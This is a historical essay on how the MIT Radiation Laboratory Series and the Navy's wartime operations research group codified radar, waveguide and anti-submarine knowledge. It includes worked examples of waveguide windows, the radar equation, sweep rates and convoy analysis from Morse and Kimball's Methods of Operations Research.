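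The equation is still hard to solve exactly, so the group often used a variational method, which gives a good value for the circuit element from an imperfect guess at the field. Small errors in the guess cancel to first order in the formula for the element. If the guess is off by about 10 per cent, the answer is off by something like 1 per cent. In another method, a theorist first solved the much easier problem of a steady field with the same geometry, then corrected the result for the few modes that mattered most.

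Nathan Marcuvitz, an electrical engineer, headed the experimental group and showed the theorists how to express their solutions as circuits that a designer could use. For a year he and Schwinger lived in the same rented house near Harvard Square. Schwinger worked all night and slept all day. Marcuvitz would wake him at half past seven in the evening for dinner, and they would often discuss their research until midnight. The handbook that later engineers could use instead of consulting an expert grew partly out of these conversations.

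Microwave engineers also measured things in an unusual way. Purcell observed that they measured wavelength and power in absolute terms and most other things as ratios. To study a reflection, they slid a small probe along a slot in the pipe. The outgoing and returning waves add in some places and cancel in others, creating a fixed pattern of strong and weak field that the probe detects. The ratio of the strongest field to the weakest gives the size of the reflection, and the positions of the weak points give its timing.

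Marcuvitz described a precise version of this. The experimenter closes the far end of the pipe with a movable metal plate, shifts the plate in steps and records where the weak point falls on the near side each time. The readings should follow a curve determined by three numbers, which are equivalent to the three values of the circuit. At wavelengths near 3 centimetres, the measured points differed from the curve by an average of less than 0.0005 of a wavelength in the guide, or about 0.02 millimetres. The main source of error was then machining, because machinists could not reliably locate the ends of a part to within a thousandth of an inch over a few inches. Marcuvitz therefore showed how to choose a circuit whose element values did not depend on that distance.

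The results fill chapters 4 to 8 of the handbook, which contain 81 numbered sections on structures such as windows, posts, bends and junctions. A typical section has a drawing, an equivalent circuit, formulas, graphs and a paragraph headed "Restrictions", which gives the wavelengths for which the formulas hold and often estimates their error. Workers whose names appear only in the preface did most of the arithmetic. Marcuvitz wrote that the effort behind a section was often out of all proportion to its length.

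Engineers had already collected design data during the war. *Microwave Transmission Design Data* (1944) drew on research at the Sperry Gyroscope Company, unpublished notes by the physicist W. W. Hansen, and sources it could not name because of wartime security. Marcuvitz also regretted that he could not properly document his sources, but the reasons he gave were that too many people had contributed and that much of the material had become standard.

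The Series published its three books on waveguides in an inconvenient order. The volume on measurement appeared in 1947. *Principles of Microwave Circuits*, by Montgomery and colleagues, followed in 1948, but it left out the field calculations and referred readers to the *Waveguide Handbook*. Marcuvitz wrote most of that book after the laboratory had closed, and it did not appear until 1951. For three years, readers could learn from the Series how to use equivalent circuits but did not have its main table of values.

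### A worked example

Take a rectangular waveguide of inside width a. A very thin metal plate across it has a central opening of width d that runs the full height of the pipe. The electric field is parallel to the edges of the opening. This is a symmetrical inductive window, and its equivalent circuit is a single element connected across the line. The value of the element is its susceptance B, which engineers state as a fraction of Y₀, the characteristic admittance of the guide. To a first approximation,

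B/Y₀ ≈ −(λg/a) cot²(πd/2a)

where λg is the wavelength inside the guide. The minus sign means that the window behaves like a coil and not like a capacitor.

A common guide for 3-centimetre radar is 0.90 inches, or 22.86 millimetres, wide inside. At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 30.0 millimetres in open air and 30.0/√(1 − (30.0/45.72)²), or about 39.7 millimetres, in the guide. If the opening is half the width of the guide, the cotangent is 1 and B/Y₀ is about −1.74. A single element across a line with no other reflections reflects b²/(4 + b²) of the power, where b is B/Y₀, so the window should reflect about 43 per cent.

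The first approximation is a little too high because it treats all the modes that die away as if the field were steady. Marcuvitz gave a fuller formula that corrects for this, mostly by accounting for the next symmetrical mode, which has three half-waves across the guide. In this example, the correction makes the window about 12 per cent less effective, changing B/Y₀ to about −1.55 and lowering the reflected share to between 37 and 38 per cent. Marcuvitz estimated the fuller formula's error at less than 1 per cent when the wavelength in air lies between a and 2a, as it does here.

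An engineer could check this with the sliding probe. If 37.5 per cent of the power is reflected, the strongest field in the pipe is about 4.2 times the weakest. A very different reading would point to a badly cut window, a faulty measurement or another reflection elsewhere in the line.

The same formula gives a reflection of about 96 per cent of the power for an opening a quarter of the width of the guide, and about 2 per cent for one three-quarters of the width. It also works in reverse, which made it useful in a workshop. An engineer who has measured an unwanted reflection can calculate the size and position of the window that will cancel it, and so needs to cut the metal only once.

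Marcuvitz reported tests of similar calculations for round metal posts in a guide of this size. At a wavelength of 3.20 centimetres, measurements for a thin post agreed with theory to within the experimental accuracy of a few per cent, unless the post was close to a side wall.

### The radar equation

Purcell's chapter in volume 1, *Radar System Engineering* (1947), derives the basic equation for a radar's range by tracing the power of a pulse out to the target and back.

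Suppose that the transmitter sends a pulse of power P. If it radiated equally in all directions, the power at distance R would be spread over a sphere of area 4πR². The antenna concentrates it towards the target by a factor G, its gain, so the power arriving per square metre is

PG/(4πR²)

The target intercepts some of this and scatters it. Its radar cross-section σ is the area that would have to collect the arriving power and scatter it equally in all directions to produce the actual echo. The scattered power spreads over another sphere on the way back, so the power per square metre at the radar is

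PGσ/(4πR²)²

An antenna with gain G collects power from an effective area of Gλ²/4π, where λ is the wavelength. Multiplying by this area gives the power of the received echo:

S = PG²λ²σ/((4π)³R⁴)

The range limit is the distance at which S falls to the weakest echo that the receiver and its operator can detect, S_min. Solving for R gives

R⁴ = PG²λ²σ/((4π)³S_min)

The fourth power appears because the pulse spreads out twice, once on the way to the target and once on the way back. Doubling the range therefore takes 2⁴, or 16, times the power.

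A 10-centimetre radar might have a pulse power of 100 kilowatts and a dish about a metre across, with a gain of about 600. If the weakest echo it can use, S_min, is 10⁻¹³ watts, it can detect a target with a cross-section of 10 square metres at roughly 65 kilometres. That echo has a million-million-millionth of the power of the pulse. Doubling the range to 130 kilometres by power alone would require a pulse power of 1.6 million watts.

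A designer can use the equation to compare improvements before building any of them. Doubling the width of the dish makes G four times as large, and because G is squared in the equation, this doubles the range. But it also halves the width of the beam, which then takes longer to search the same sky. Either halving S_min or doubling the transmitter power extends the range by 19 per cent.

Two parts of the problem still depended largely on measurement. The first was the value of σ, which the equation defines but does not supply. The echo from an aircraft can change many times over as the aircraft turns through a few degrees. The second was propagation, because the equation assumes empty space. Over the sea, waves reflected from the surface can strengthen or cancel the direct ones, and layers in the air can bend the beam. Volume 13 has long chapters on these effects, including one on experimental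 studies of refraction.

### Measuring the faintest visible echo

S_min is only partly a property of the receiver. Heat makes the electrons in any circuit move at random, which produces noise with an average power of kTB, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree), T is the absolute temperature and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the receiver accepts. At room temperature and a bandwidth of one million cycles per second, this power is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts. If defects in the receiver make the noise 25 times greater, the total is 10⁻¹³ watts, the value used for S_min above.

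But whether a radar set could detect a certain signal depended on the operator as well as the noise power. On the simplest radar screen, a bright line runs from left to right to show distance and jumps upward where there is an echo. Noise covers the line with random spikes that look like grass. A weak echo looks like another spike, except that it keeps returning in the same place. Some operators noticed this sooner than others, and a cautious operator would report fewer echoes than a bold one looking at the same screen.

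*Threshold Signals* (1950), edited by Lawson and Uhlenbeck, describes experiments that removed most of this dependence. The experimenters put an artificial echo of known strength at one of several possible positions on the screen, chosen at random. The observer had to name the position, guessing when unsure, so even a cautious observer could not withhold an answer. The experimenters also knew how often pure guessing would succeed, which would be one time in six if there were six positions.

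The experimenters ran many trials at different echo strengths and plotted the share of correct answers against the power of the echo. They called this plot a betting curve. It stays near chance for very weak echoes and approaches 100 per cent for strong ones. The threshold was the power at which the observer reached a fixed score, usually 90 per cent. This gave S_min a definition that other laboratories could use, and the experimenters could change one radar setting at a time and see how far the threshold moved.

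A receiver with a narrow bandwidth responds too slowly to follow a short pulse, so the echo comes out low and smeared. A wide bandwidth preserves the pulse but admits more noise. In the experiments, the best bandwidth for a visual display was about 1.2 divided by the length of the pulse, or 1.2 million cycles per second for a pulse of one microsecond. A designer could miss this value by a moderate amount without losing much performance.

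This rule also implies that doubling the pulse length halves the best bandwidth and the noise it lets in, so an echo of about half the power should be detectable. But a longer pulse makes it harder to tell apart targets at similar distances. Two targets in the same direction produce separate echoes only if they are more than about 150 metres apart for each microsecond of pulse length.

The effect of the repetition rate, the number of pulses per second, was less obvious. The weakest echo an observer could see fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pulses, so sending four times as many pulses lowered this threshold only to about half. An echo adds the same amount at the same place on every sweep, while noise varies at random, and the random variation in an average of n sweeps shrinks by a factor of √n. The observer's eye and memory, helped by the afterglow of the screen,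 averaged the sweeps, which is also how people could detect echoes weaker than the noise in a single sweep.

These results imply that extra transmitter power is better used for stronger or longer pulses than for more frequent ones. Doubling the power of each pulse, its length or the repetition rate doubles the average power the transmitter must supply. Doubling the pulse power or length halves the threshold or has an equivalent effect, but doubling the repetition rate improves it by a factor of only 1.4. The repetition rate is also limited because an echo should return before the next pulse leaves. At 1,000 pulses per second, an echo has time to return from at most 150 kilometres away.

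The volume also gives a theoretical limit on how well an observer can perform. Arnold Siegert, a physicist who wrote about radar targets elsewhere in the Series, proposed an "ideal observer" who knows the exact statistics of the noise and makes the fewest possible errors. No display or training could help an operator do better with the same signals. A designer could therefore compare a real operator with this ideal to judge whether a better screen was worth building.

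### What theory replaced and what it left alone

In both cases, the Series gave designers something they could calculate with, rather than a record of what skilled people said about their work. The *Waveguide Handbook* provides a calculation that makes most of the filing of an iris unnecessary, without explaining how an experienced fitter knew where to file. Lawson and Uhlenbeck's volume reports experiments that measured how well people spotted faint echoes, and a designer could put the resulting number into the radar equation without knowing how the operator's eye worked. Some of this skill may have been what Collins calls somatic, and hard for anyone to state, but it could be left unstated because there was now a way to design radar without it.

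The Series could turn microwave practice into theory because good general theory already existed. Maxwell's equations were about eighty years old, and nobody doubted that they applied to a metal pipe. The theory of random noise was newer, but it gave definite predictions about averages and fluctuations. In both cases, the problem was getting from the general theory to the numbers a designer wanted.

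Waveguide parts were also well suited to theory. Montgomery and colleagues dealt with linear parts, in which doubling the incoming wave doubles everything that comes out. Most microwave parts lose so little energy that a theorist can usually treat the metal as a perfect conductor. Many are symmetrical, because identical pipes are easy to join in a regular pattern. Parts cut to the same dimensions behave in the same way, so a measurement in one laboratory could test a calculation made in another.

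Even so, the *Waveguide Handbook* is partly empirical. Marcuvitz included measurements where the theory did not cover a case or did not agree with experiment. His formula for a round hole in a plate across a circular pipe assumed a plate of zero thickness. Real plates are thicker and reflect more, so for comparison with rough measurements he used a slightly smaller hole in the formula to allow approximately for the thickness.

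The methods in Purcell's volume did not cover nonlinear devices, and he named three important ones in microwave work: the oscillator, the gas switch and the crystal detector. The Series covers these in its volumes on magnetrons, klystrons, duplexers and crystal rectifiers.

### Crystal rectifiers

A crystal rectifier descends from the "cat's whisker" in early radio sets. A fine tungsten wire presses on a small piece of silicon, and current flows through the contact much more easily in one direction than in the other. In a radar receiver, the crystal combines the echo with a steady wave from a local oscillator to produce a much lower-frequency signal, which ordinary tubes can amplify. A noisy crystal raises S_min for the whole radar, so a small defect at the contact could cancel out range that the designers had worked hard to gain elsewhere.

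Henry Torrey, at the Radiation Laboratory, coordinated the wartime research on crystals. Among the outside groups, the University of Pennsylvania concentrated on silicon and Purdue University on germanium. Torrey and Charles Whitmer then wrote volume 15, *Crystal Rectifiers* (1948). They could draw on the quantum theory of solids to explain why a contact between a metal and a semiconductor rectifies, and on circuit theory to describe how a finished crystal behaves in a receiver.

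The theory was much less help in making a crystal rectifier. Manufacturers started with very pure silicon and added a trace of another element, often boron. They cut it into small pieces, polished the surface, heated it and etched it with acid. They sharpened the tungsten wire electrically and bent it into a spring. In the final adjustment, a worker brought the wire into contact with the silicon and tapped the cartridge lightly while watching its electrical readings, because tapping could improve the contact and make it more stable. Wax then held the parts in place.

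Physicists could explain the effects of some of these steps, such as how the added element changed silicon's conductivity. But a manufacturer could not calculate a crystal's noise from its recipe the way Marcuvitz could calculate the reflection from a window. The important region was a tiny contact whose surface nobody could examine in detail, and two crystals made the same way could perform differently.

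The industry dealt with this by testing. A factory that could not predict which crystals would be good could still measure each one and reject the bad ones. Going by the chapter starting pages that Knight lists, manufacturing techniques take up 32 pages of the book, while the three chapters before them, on measuring loss and noise, on burnout and on test equipment, take up just over 100. An appendix lists the types of crystal and their specifications.

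## How naval analysts' reports became Methods of Operations Research, 1942 to 1951

Naval analysts had no basic theory like Maxwell's equations to work from. By the end of the war, the Operations Research Group had spent three and a half years answering particular questions, such as how to arrange aircraft around a convoy or how deep an air-dropped bomb should explode. In *Methods of Operations Research*, Morse and Kimball (1951) tried to derive from these answers a general method that people outside the Navy could learn.

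Record-keeping was one of the group's original purposes. In March 1942, when Captain Baker wrote to ask for scientists, he praised Britain's records of the war against submarines and the analyses based on them. American records were poorer, and he was uneasy about accepting British conclusions that no American agency could check against the data. He wanted figures on hours flown, submarines sighted and attacked, and ships sunk in each area, and he proposed five people for statistics and five for analysis. But he also quoted a warning from the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command that a section that only produced routine statistics would be of "very limited value".

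### The group's papers

The early work was close to what Baker had asked for. A dozen of the group's first 33 memoranda were regular statistical reports on the submarine war in the western Atlantic. By the end of 1945 the group's own list had about 290 numbered papers, a few of them listed twice.

| Series | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Hunting enemy submarines | 98 |
| American submarines in the Pacific | 70 |
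| General memoranda, from May 1942 | 50 |
| Central office: search, radar, gunfire, landings | 35 |
| Naval air operations | 25 |
| Defence of ships against aircraft | 12 |

Some of the later titles are more general. "A Basic Theory of Aircraft Search Plans" dates from January 1944. In June 1945 an analyst wrote about measures of effectiveness for the defence of a naval task force. These measures are the numbers chosen to judge how well an operation is doing. Notes on probability in bombing followed in July. *Methods of Operations Research* has chapters on probability and measures of effectiveness, and some of this wartime writing probably went into them. Readers cannot check this because Morse and Kimball's bibliography covers only unclassified articles.

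In the autumn of 1944 the group also set up a section of about five people to work on the mathematical theory of naval warfare. They helped colleagues with difficult calculations and began their own studies, such as how a searcher should divide effort between areas. By the end of 1945 they had written most of a textbook on search. They were harder to accuse of neglecting the war than Rabi was, because the fleet based its search plans on their theory.

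The group also kept its raw material. Its Washington office received about 1,600 reports in an average month and kept about 600. By the end of the war it had about 15,000 items on file, with a card index by subject. Its staff had put nearly all the important data on American naval operations onto punched cards, which machines could sort and tabulate. An author who doubted a wartime conclusion could go back to the records of the attacks.

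### Who could read them

The group wrote mainly for naval officers, to suggest an action or to give them technical background for a decision. Such a paper had to make its recommendation clear, but it did not have to teach the officer to do the next analysis himself. When a paper went to many offices, the group made it more readable and gave it a stronger binding.

Some of the most widely read work did not carry the group's name. Years of studies on search went into Fleet Tactical Publication 223, the Navy's official anti-submarine doctrine. The group's list of papers leaves out such contributions because nobody could separate them from the rest of an official manual.

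The Navy controlled all further circulation. From July 1943 the group had to send its anti-submarine findings through the Tenth Fleet, which directed that campaign. OSRD's own laboratories received only what the Tenth Fleet authorised. After October 1944, any command that borrowed a team of analysts decided who saw that team's papers. Scientists outside the war effort and managers in industry saw none of this work.

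### Three books from a shrinking group

In August 1945 the group had about seventy scientists and cost about $800,000 a year. Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the fleet, recommended keeping it at a quarter of that size in peacetime. CNA, the research organisation descended from the group, reports that King and Navy Secretary James Forrestal wanted an academic institution to run it, to protect its independence. MIT took over the contract that November, and around the same time the Navy renamed the group the Operations Evaluation Group.

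The group therefore had more continuity than the Radiation Laboratory, because it kept its files and a core of experienced people. But only 15 or 20 of its veterans were interested in staying. According to Merrill, a retired engineer from the Navy's undersea warfare laboratory at New London, the group hurried to document its methods because it feared losing them as members returned to their old careers. He dates the writing of three books to 1946. The work on the search textbook shows that some of the text was older, so 1946 is better understood as the year the group put the books together.

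The first, *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946), was a history of the submarine campaign. It divided the war into seven periods, each with its own German tactics, and then analysed convoys, attacks, search and countermeasures. The group circulated it in duplicated form on 10 April 1946 as its Report No. 51, and Columbia University Press then printed it. It was also volume 3 of the summary report by Division 6, the part of the National Defense Research Committee that dealt with submarine warfare. The Navy classified it as Confidential.

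Sternhell and Thorndike drew on letters, notes, informal memoranda and even conversations. One of their chief aims was to write down a fair sample of this material, whose status until then had "verged on that of folklore". The organisation had produced 290 numbered papers in less than four years but had still left a good deal unwritten. Much of it seems to have been uncodified in the economists' sense, because two editors could record a sample of it within a year of the war's end once that was their job.

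They also warned readers against using the book to predict future submarine warfare. Each side had kept countering the other's new weapons and tactics, so hardly any conclusion had stayed valid for long. They thought the methods of evaluation were of more general interest than the results. On that view, a book about methods would stay useful longer than a history or a tactical manual.

The other two books dealt with methods. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, brought together its work on finding submarines and protecting ships in *Search and Screening* (1946). The Library of Congress lists the National Defense Research Committee's edition under a longer title, *A theoretical basis for methods of search and screening*. The third book was the classified edition of *Methods of Operations Research*. In his foreword to the submarine history, Morse said both books were still to come.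 *Methods* was probably the group's Report No. 54, a number that appears under 1946 in The Online Books Page's *More about United States. Office of Scientific Research and Development*.

### How Morse and Kimball assembled the book

George Kimball, a chemist at Columbia University, had been the group's deputy director. He and Morse wrote in their preface that the book should have either no authors' names or "several pages of names", because various people had written parts of it during the war and at its end. The two men collected these parts, rewrote some in the light of later knowledge, expanded others so that more readers could follow them, and added chapters on organisation and general procedure. They compared the result to a mosaic they had tried to cement into a fairly logical structure.

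Morse and Kimball took most of their examples from their own group, though they tried to include work by others. They named none of the many people in the United States and England who had helped with discussion and criticism, because naming a few would slight the rest. Sternhell and Thorndike did not assign credit either, and said only that the work came from various British and American research groups, military services and civilian agencies.

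This was fair to a large group of contributors, but a reader puzzled by one of Morse and Kimball's examples could write only to Morse or Kimball. Readers of the Series could usually trace a chapter to its author or editor. Tidman's *The Operations Evaluation Group*, a book-length history of the group, came out in 1984, almost forty years after the war and about as late as Guerlac's history of the Radiation Laboratory.

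The public edition of Morse and Kimball has 158 pages, about a hundredth of the length of the Series, but the Radiation Laboratory had more than fifty times as many staff as the naval group. Including Sternhell and Thorndike's volume, which has more than 190 pages, the naval analysts wrote at least as many pages per member as the radar engineers.

Organising the work was much simpler. Ridenour had needed a whole office and hundreds of contributors, but Morse and Kimball started from existing text, and two people could keep all of it in mind. A Columbia University office that prepared wartime summary reports also helped the naval group by getting the manuscript and illustrations of the submarine history ready for the printer.

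The *Waveguide Handbook* had to cover dozens of structures because an engineer might have to build any of them. Morse and Kimball could choose a few cases to illustrate a method, since nobody would face the Battle of the Atlantic again. They left most of the 290 papers in the files, and for years outsiders could not read them to judge how typical the chosen cases were.

### The public edition of 1951

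Morse and Kimball gave secrecy as the main reason for a public edition. They wrote that most scientists and military men had not appreciated operations research during the war because no information about it was freely available. They argued that the experience would be lost unless some of it reached scientists and engineers as well as the armed services. Merrill's explanation, that the group feared losing knowledge as its members left, fits the classified edition better, because a secret book could preserve that knowledge for the Navy but not for universities or companies.

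By 1950 operations research was known outside the services. Physics Today's *Operations research with special reference to nonmilitary research* cites a February 1947 article by Charles Kittel in *Science*, three British articles from 1948 and a 1947 book on British science in the war. From these a reader could learn that the field existed and what it had achieved. Morse and Kimball's book added techniques the reader could work through.

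They needed such a book because they defined operations research as a scientific method. They admitted that executives, military staffs and efficiency experts had used some of its techniques before, but argued that a scientific method is an organised activity, applicable to many kinds of problem and "capable of being taught", rather than the occasional use of a technique. Operations research would not meet this definition if only veterans of the wartime group could do it.

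The field also needed new people. Morse and Kimball thought that starting it had required highly able research scientists, who had joined during the war because lives and national freedom were at stake. In peacetime most such scientists preferred pure science, so the field would have to train its own recruits. One stated purpose of the book was to tell science students that they could make a career in operations research. Several American universities had already started classes by April 1950, when the preface was written.

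The editors had to change little to make the book public. The government declassified it after they modified "a few examples", which they did not identify in the preface. They completely rewrote the first and last chapters to update them and discuss uses outside the military, and they now also addressed the book to industrial and merchandising executives. The rewritten chapters take up 19 pages and the other six 126, so about four-fifths of the book came from the naval version. The Technology Press, MIT's publishing house, published it jointly with John Wiley & Sons. The press claimed copyright only in the two rewritten chapters, and the other six appeared by courtesy of OSRD and the Navy. Merrill reports later translations into Russian and Japanese.

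Security delayed this book more than it delayed the Series, which was written for the public from the start. Morse and Kimball's text began as secret work, and civilian readers waited about five years for it. Some of the group's other papers took longer. In April 1946 the group issued a Confidential study comparing systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns, based on tests aboard the training ship USS *Wyoming*. The Navy did not declassify it until 1973, according to NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons. This may be because editors can alter a few examples and leave a method intact, while a test report without its measurements has little left to publish, or because nobody asked for the study sooner.

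Most of the examples in the first chapter were still military in 1951. Morse and Kimball explained that analysts had worked on military applications first and had had longer to think about their implications. They expected that there would be as many examples from industry and civilian government in another five years. Until then, readers in industry had to learn the method from military examples, such as depth charges and convoys.

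## How Morse and Kimball turned wartime cases into a method

The first case that Morse and Kimball worked through was a queue at a field mess, where soldiers cleaned their mess kits in four tubs, two for washing and two for rinsing. An analyst on his first day noticed that washing took three times as long as rinsing, and suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. After the change, no queue formed on most days.

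If washing took three minutes and rinsing took one, the two washing tubs could handle 40 soldiers an hour and the two rinsing tubs 120. After the change, each stage could handle 60, so the flow rose by 50 per cent. That can be enough to get rid of a queue. If 50 soldiers arrive every hour, the queue grows by ten an hour under the old arrangement, while the new one can handle them all.

Morse and Kimball called the example trivial and thought any intelligent person could have found the answer. The analyst's contribution was to ask how long each stage took. His suggestion needed no new equipment, and he made it to someone who could act on it. Soldiers in the line may well have had the same idea, but it never reached anyone with the authority to move the tubs.

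The naval cases follow a longer procedure. The analyst chooses a measure of effectiveness, calculates it from records of past operations, and compares it with the best value theory allows. If the gap is large, he looks for the cause, persuades the command to change the tactic, and measures again.

### Sweep rates

Searching suited this procedure because crews repeat the same simple action many times under similar conditions. The number of sightings is a poor measure of how well they do it, since a squadron that flies twice as many hours should see twice as many submarines. Sightings per hour is better, but it still depends on how many submarines there are and how large an area they occupy. The operational sweep rate corrects for both:

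Q_op = CA/(NT)

Here C is the number of sightings, A the area searched, N the estimated number of submarines in that area and T the hours flown. Suppose aircraft spend 1,000 hours over 130,000 square miles of sea containing 13 submarines, and make 30 sightings. Each aircraft then effectively covers 300 square miles an hour, which is the sweep rate.

An analyst can calculate the theoretical sweep rate without any operational records:

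Q_th = 2Rv

R is the effective detection range on either side, and v is the searcher's speed. A patrol plane whose crew can see a surfaced submarine 10 miles away on either side sweeps a strip 20 miles wide. At 150 knots it covers 3,000 square miles an hour.

An American submarine looking for merchant ships travelled about 200 miles a day and could see a ship 15 to 20 miles away on either side, so it could search 6,000 to 8,000 square miles a day. Records from two patrol areas showed about the same rate, so the lookouts there were missing few ships and better training would have gained little. In a third area the rate was much lower, because enemy patrols forced the submarines to spend more time submerged. Morse and Kimball suggested moving some of those submarines to one of the other areas, where a submarine found as many ships per day at less risk.

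### The hemibel

Morse and Kimball used a unit they called the hemibel to decide which discrepancies between theoretical and operational values deserved attention. A bel is a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, so a hemibel, or half a bel, is a factor of √10, about 3. If the operational value was within a hemibel of the theoretical one, adjusting the details of the operation was very unlikely to improve it much. A wider gap meant something was probably wrong and worth finding.

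They had two reasons for such a coarse rule. Successful studies usually improved an operation by a factor of 3, 10 or more, so greater precision at the start only added detail. The data were also rough. An analyst might know the number of submarines in an area only to within a factor of 3, so the calculated sweep rate could be no more accurate than that.

Morse and Kimball meant the rule for a first survey, and some of their cases depend on much smaller differences. The Navy had introduced an electric torpedo that left no wake but ran at 29 knots, compared with 46 for the steam torpedoes. In attacks on merchant ships, salvos of steam torpedoes succeeded only 1.14 times as often as salvos of electric ones. Analysts estimated that if American submarines had carried only electric torpedoes in 1944, the enemy would have lost about 100 fewer merchant ships. They recommended steam torpedoes for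 merchant targets and electric ones for large warships.

In another case, submarine captains feared that Japanese aircraft were homing on their aircraft-warning radar, because they saw more planes with the set on than with it off. The radar detected planes at about 1.4 times the distance at which lookouts could see them, so a submarine using it should have recorded about 1.4 times as many planes as one relying on lookouts. The recorded ratios in two areas were 1.4 and 1.3. The radar was attracting no extra planes, and the analysis helped end opposition to using it. A factor of 1.4 is far less than a hemibel, but here theory predicted a definite ratio and the records were good enough to check it.

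Small differences can also be due to chance. In Morse and Kimball's example, antisubmarine aircraft flew 2,600, 3,500 and 4,000 hours in three successive months and made 5, 6 and 6 contacts. The hours per contact rose from 520 to 583 to 667, which looks like a steady decline in performance. If the true rate had stayed at the three-month average of about one contact per 594 hours, the expected numbers of contacts would be 4.4, 5.9 and 6.7. A chi-squared test shows that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about nine times out of ten.

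### Explaining a low sweep rate

In two neighbouring areas, aircraft hunting submarines had an operational sweep rate of about a tenth of the theoretical 3,000 square miles an hour, a gap of two hemibels. Morse and Kimball thought that submarines staying submerged accounted for at least one hemibel, a factor of about three. In one month, when the submarines attacked more boldly and spent longer on the surface, the sweep rate in one area rose sharply. They attributed part of the remaining factor of three to lookouts, who might fly for hundreds of hours before seeing anything.

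In a third area the rate was lower by another factor of three, despite a great deal of flying. The submarines there were no more cautious, and inexperience could not explain the whole difference, since experienced squadrons also did badly. The analysts then sorted the flying hours by distance from the coast. Aircraft spent three-quarters of their time in the zone nearest the shore and less than 1 per cent in the outermost zone, where an hour of flying produced ten times as many contacts.

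Most contacts came from near the shore because nearly all the flying was done there. The planning staff had seen only where the contacts were, which might have persuaded them to send even more aircraft inshore. Moving 2,000 flying hours a month to the outer zone would have roughly doubled the contacts if the submarines had carried on as before, but they soon became more wary. Contacts in the outer zone fell to 4 or 5 per 1,000 hours, which was still about three times the inshore rate.

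The command moved only some of the flying offshore, because patrol planes had other uses near the coast. The operations officer could use a sweep rate to work out how many contacts the planes missed by flying inshore, but still had to decide whether the other benefits of inshore flying were worth missing them.

Tracking the sweep rate month by month could also show when the enemy had found a countermeasure. In early 1942 British aircraft over the Bay of Biscay, which most German submarines crossed on their way to and from the Atlantic, had a sweep rate of about 300 square miles an hour. That spring some aircraft began using radar and searchlights at night, and the rate rose. The Germans then fitted submarines with receivers that detected the radar, and by late summer the rate had dropped to about a fifth of its earlier value. From the start of 1943 the British introduced shorter-wave radar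 that these receivers could not detect, and the rate recovered by midsummer. It fell again in the autumn, when the submarines got new receivers.

### Choosing what to measure

The sweep rate is a natural measure of searching, but in other cases the answer depended largely on which measure the analyst chose. Morse and Kimball's main example is the size of Atlantic convoys. In the records for 1941 and 1942, an attack by a pack of submarines sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one, so the large convoy lost a smaller share of its ships. Someone looking only at the number of ships lost per attack might conclude that larger convoys had no advantage.

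The Allies wanted as many ships as possible to cross safely, so the right measure was the percentage lost. If an attack sinks five ships whatever the size of the convoy, a convoy of 40 loses 12.5 per cent and a convoy of 80 only 6.25 per cent. Doubling the convoy size also halves the number of convoys needed for the same traffic.

Larger convoys could have more escorts too. If n is the number of submarines in the pack and c the number of escorts, the records gave these approximate relations:

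- merchant ships sunk per attack, proportional to n/c;
- submarines sunk per attack, proportional to nc;
- submarines sunk for each merchant ship lost, proportional to c².

If combining two convoys doubles the number of escorts, the enemy should therefore lose four times as many submarines for each merchant ship it sinks. The relations were rough. The inverse relation between escorts and losses did not hold when there was only one escort, and sorting the attacks by number of escorts also partly sorted them by the size of the submarine pack. Morse and Kimball accepted this because they were looking for large effects.

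Because the command in charge of convoys had asked for the study, it could test the prediction by trying larger convoys. Losses fell by more than the analysts had predicted. Morse and Kimball explained that the Germans were losing so many submarines for each merchant ship they sank that they moved their submarines elsewhere.

That explanation gives convoy size more credit than the evidence supports. According to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*, the Allies sank 193 German submarines in the 44 months to April 1943 and 100 in the next three months, and many people's efforts contributed to the change. For example, the new British radar came into use over the Bay of Biscay that same year. The argument for measuring the percentage of ships lost does not depend on how much larger convoys contributed to the victory.

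Anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships raised a similar problem. Officers had argued for nearly a year about whether British ships in the Mediterranean should carry them, because guns were scarce and shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks. An analyst pointed out that the guns were there to protect the ship. In low-level attacks, gunfire made the bombing less accurate, and ships that fired were less than half as likely to sink as ships that had no gun or did not use it. This comparison may have overstated the guns' benefit, because a ship whose crew was taken by surprise would be both less likely to fire and easier to hit. But it addressed the right question, whether guns protected ships, and it settled the argument.

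Judging a device by whether it protected ships could also lead analysts to reject it. Nets hung from booms stopped 85 per cent of one type of German torpedo and 20 per cent of another, and covered about three-quarters of a ship's length. Given how often the Germans used each type, the nets should have stopped about 44 per cent of torpedoes. By the time of the review, about 600 ships had nets, which had saved the equivalent of three to four ships and their cargoes. Fitting the nets had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth, so the analysts recommended against fitting any more.

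To compare very different uses of aircraft, Morse and Kimball converted all of them into merchant ships saved. Their figures for British aircraft in late 1942 were:

| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Escorting convoys under threat of attack | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys | about 3 |
| Bombing submarine bases | about 1 |

The bombing figure came from about 1,100 flights, which damaged the bases enough to keep submarines from the sea for a total of about 15 months. A submarine on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships. For the Biscay figure, Morse and Kimball also had to estimate how many ships a sunk submarine was worth. They got eight by estimating what the submarine would have gone on to sink, and six from the time the Germans needed to train a new crew. Patrolling the Bay and escorting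 every convoy were about equally useful by the hemibel rule, so other considerations could decide between them.

### Depth charges

British aircraft began the war attacking submarines with ordinary bombs, which exploded on the surface and did little damage. They changed to depth charges, which explode at a set depth, but crews could not alter the setting once an attack began. Some squadrons chose 150 feet, expecting submarines to be submerged. But crews could not see a submarine that deep to attack it, and the explosion was too deep to do much harm to one near the surface. The setting was later reduced to 50 feet as a compromise, and the argument continued for a year.

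An analyst then examined where the submarine had been at the moment of attack. In 40 per cent of cases it was on the surface, and in another 10 per cent part of it was still visible. A 50-foot setting was too deep for these attacks. It suited many of the others better, but those had little chance of success at any setting, because the crew could no longer see the target and aimed much less accurately. Crews therefore needed the best setting for the submarines they had a good chance of hitting, rather than for the average submarine.

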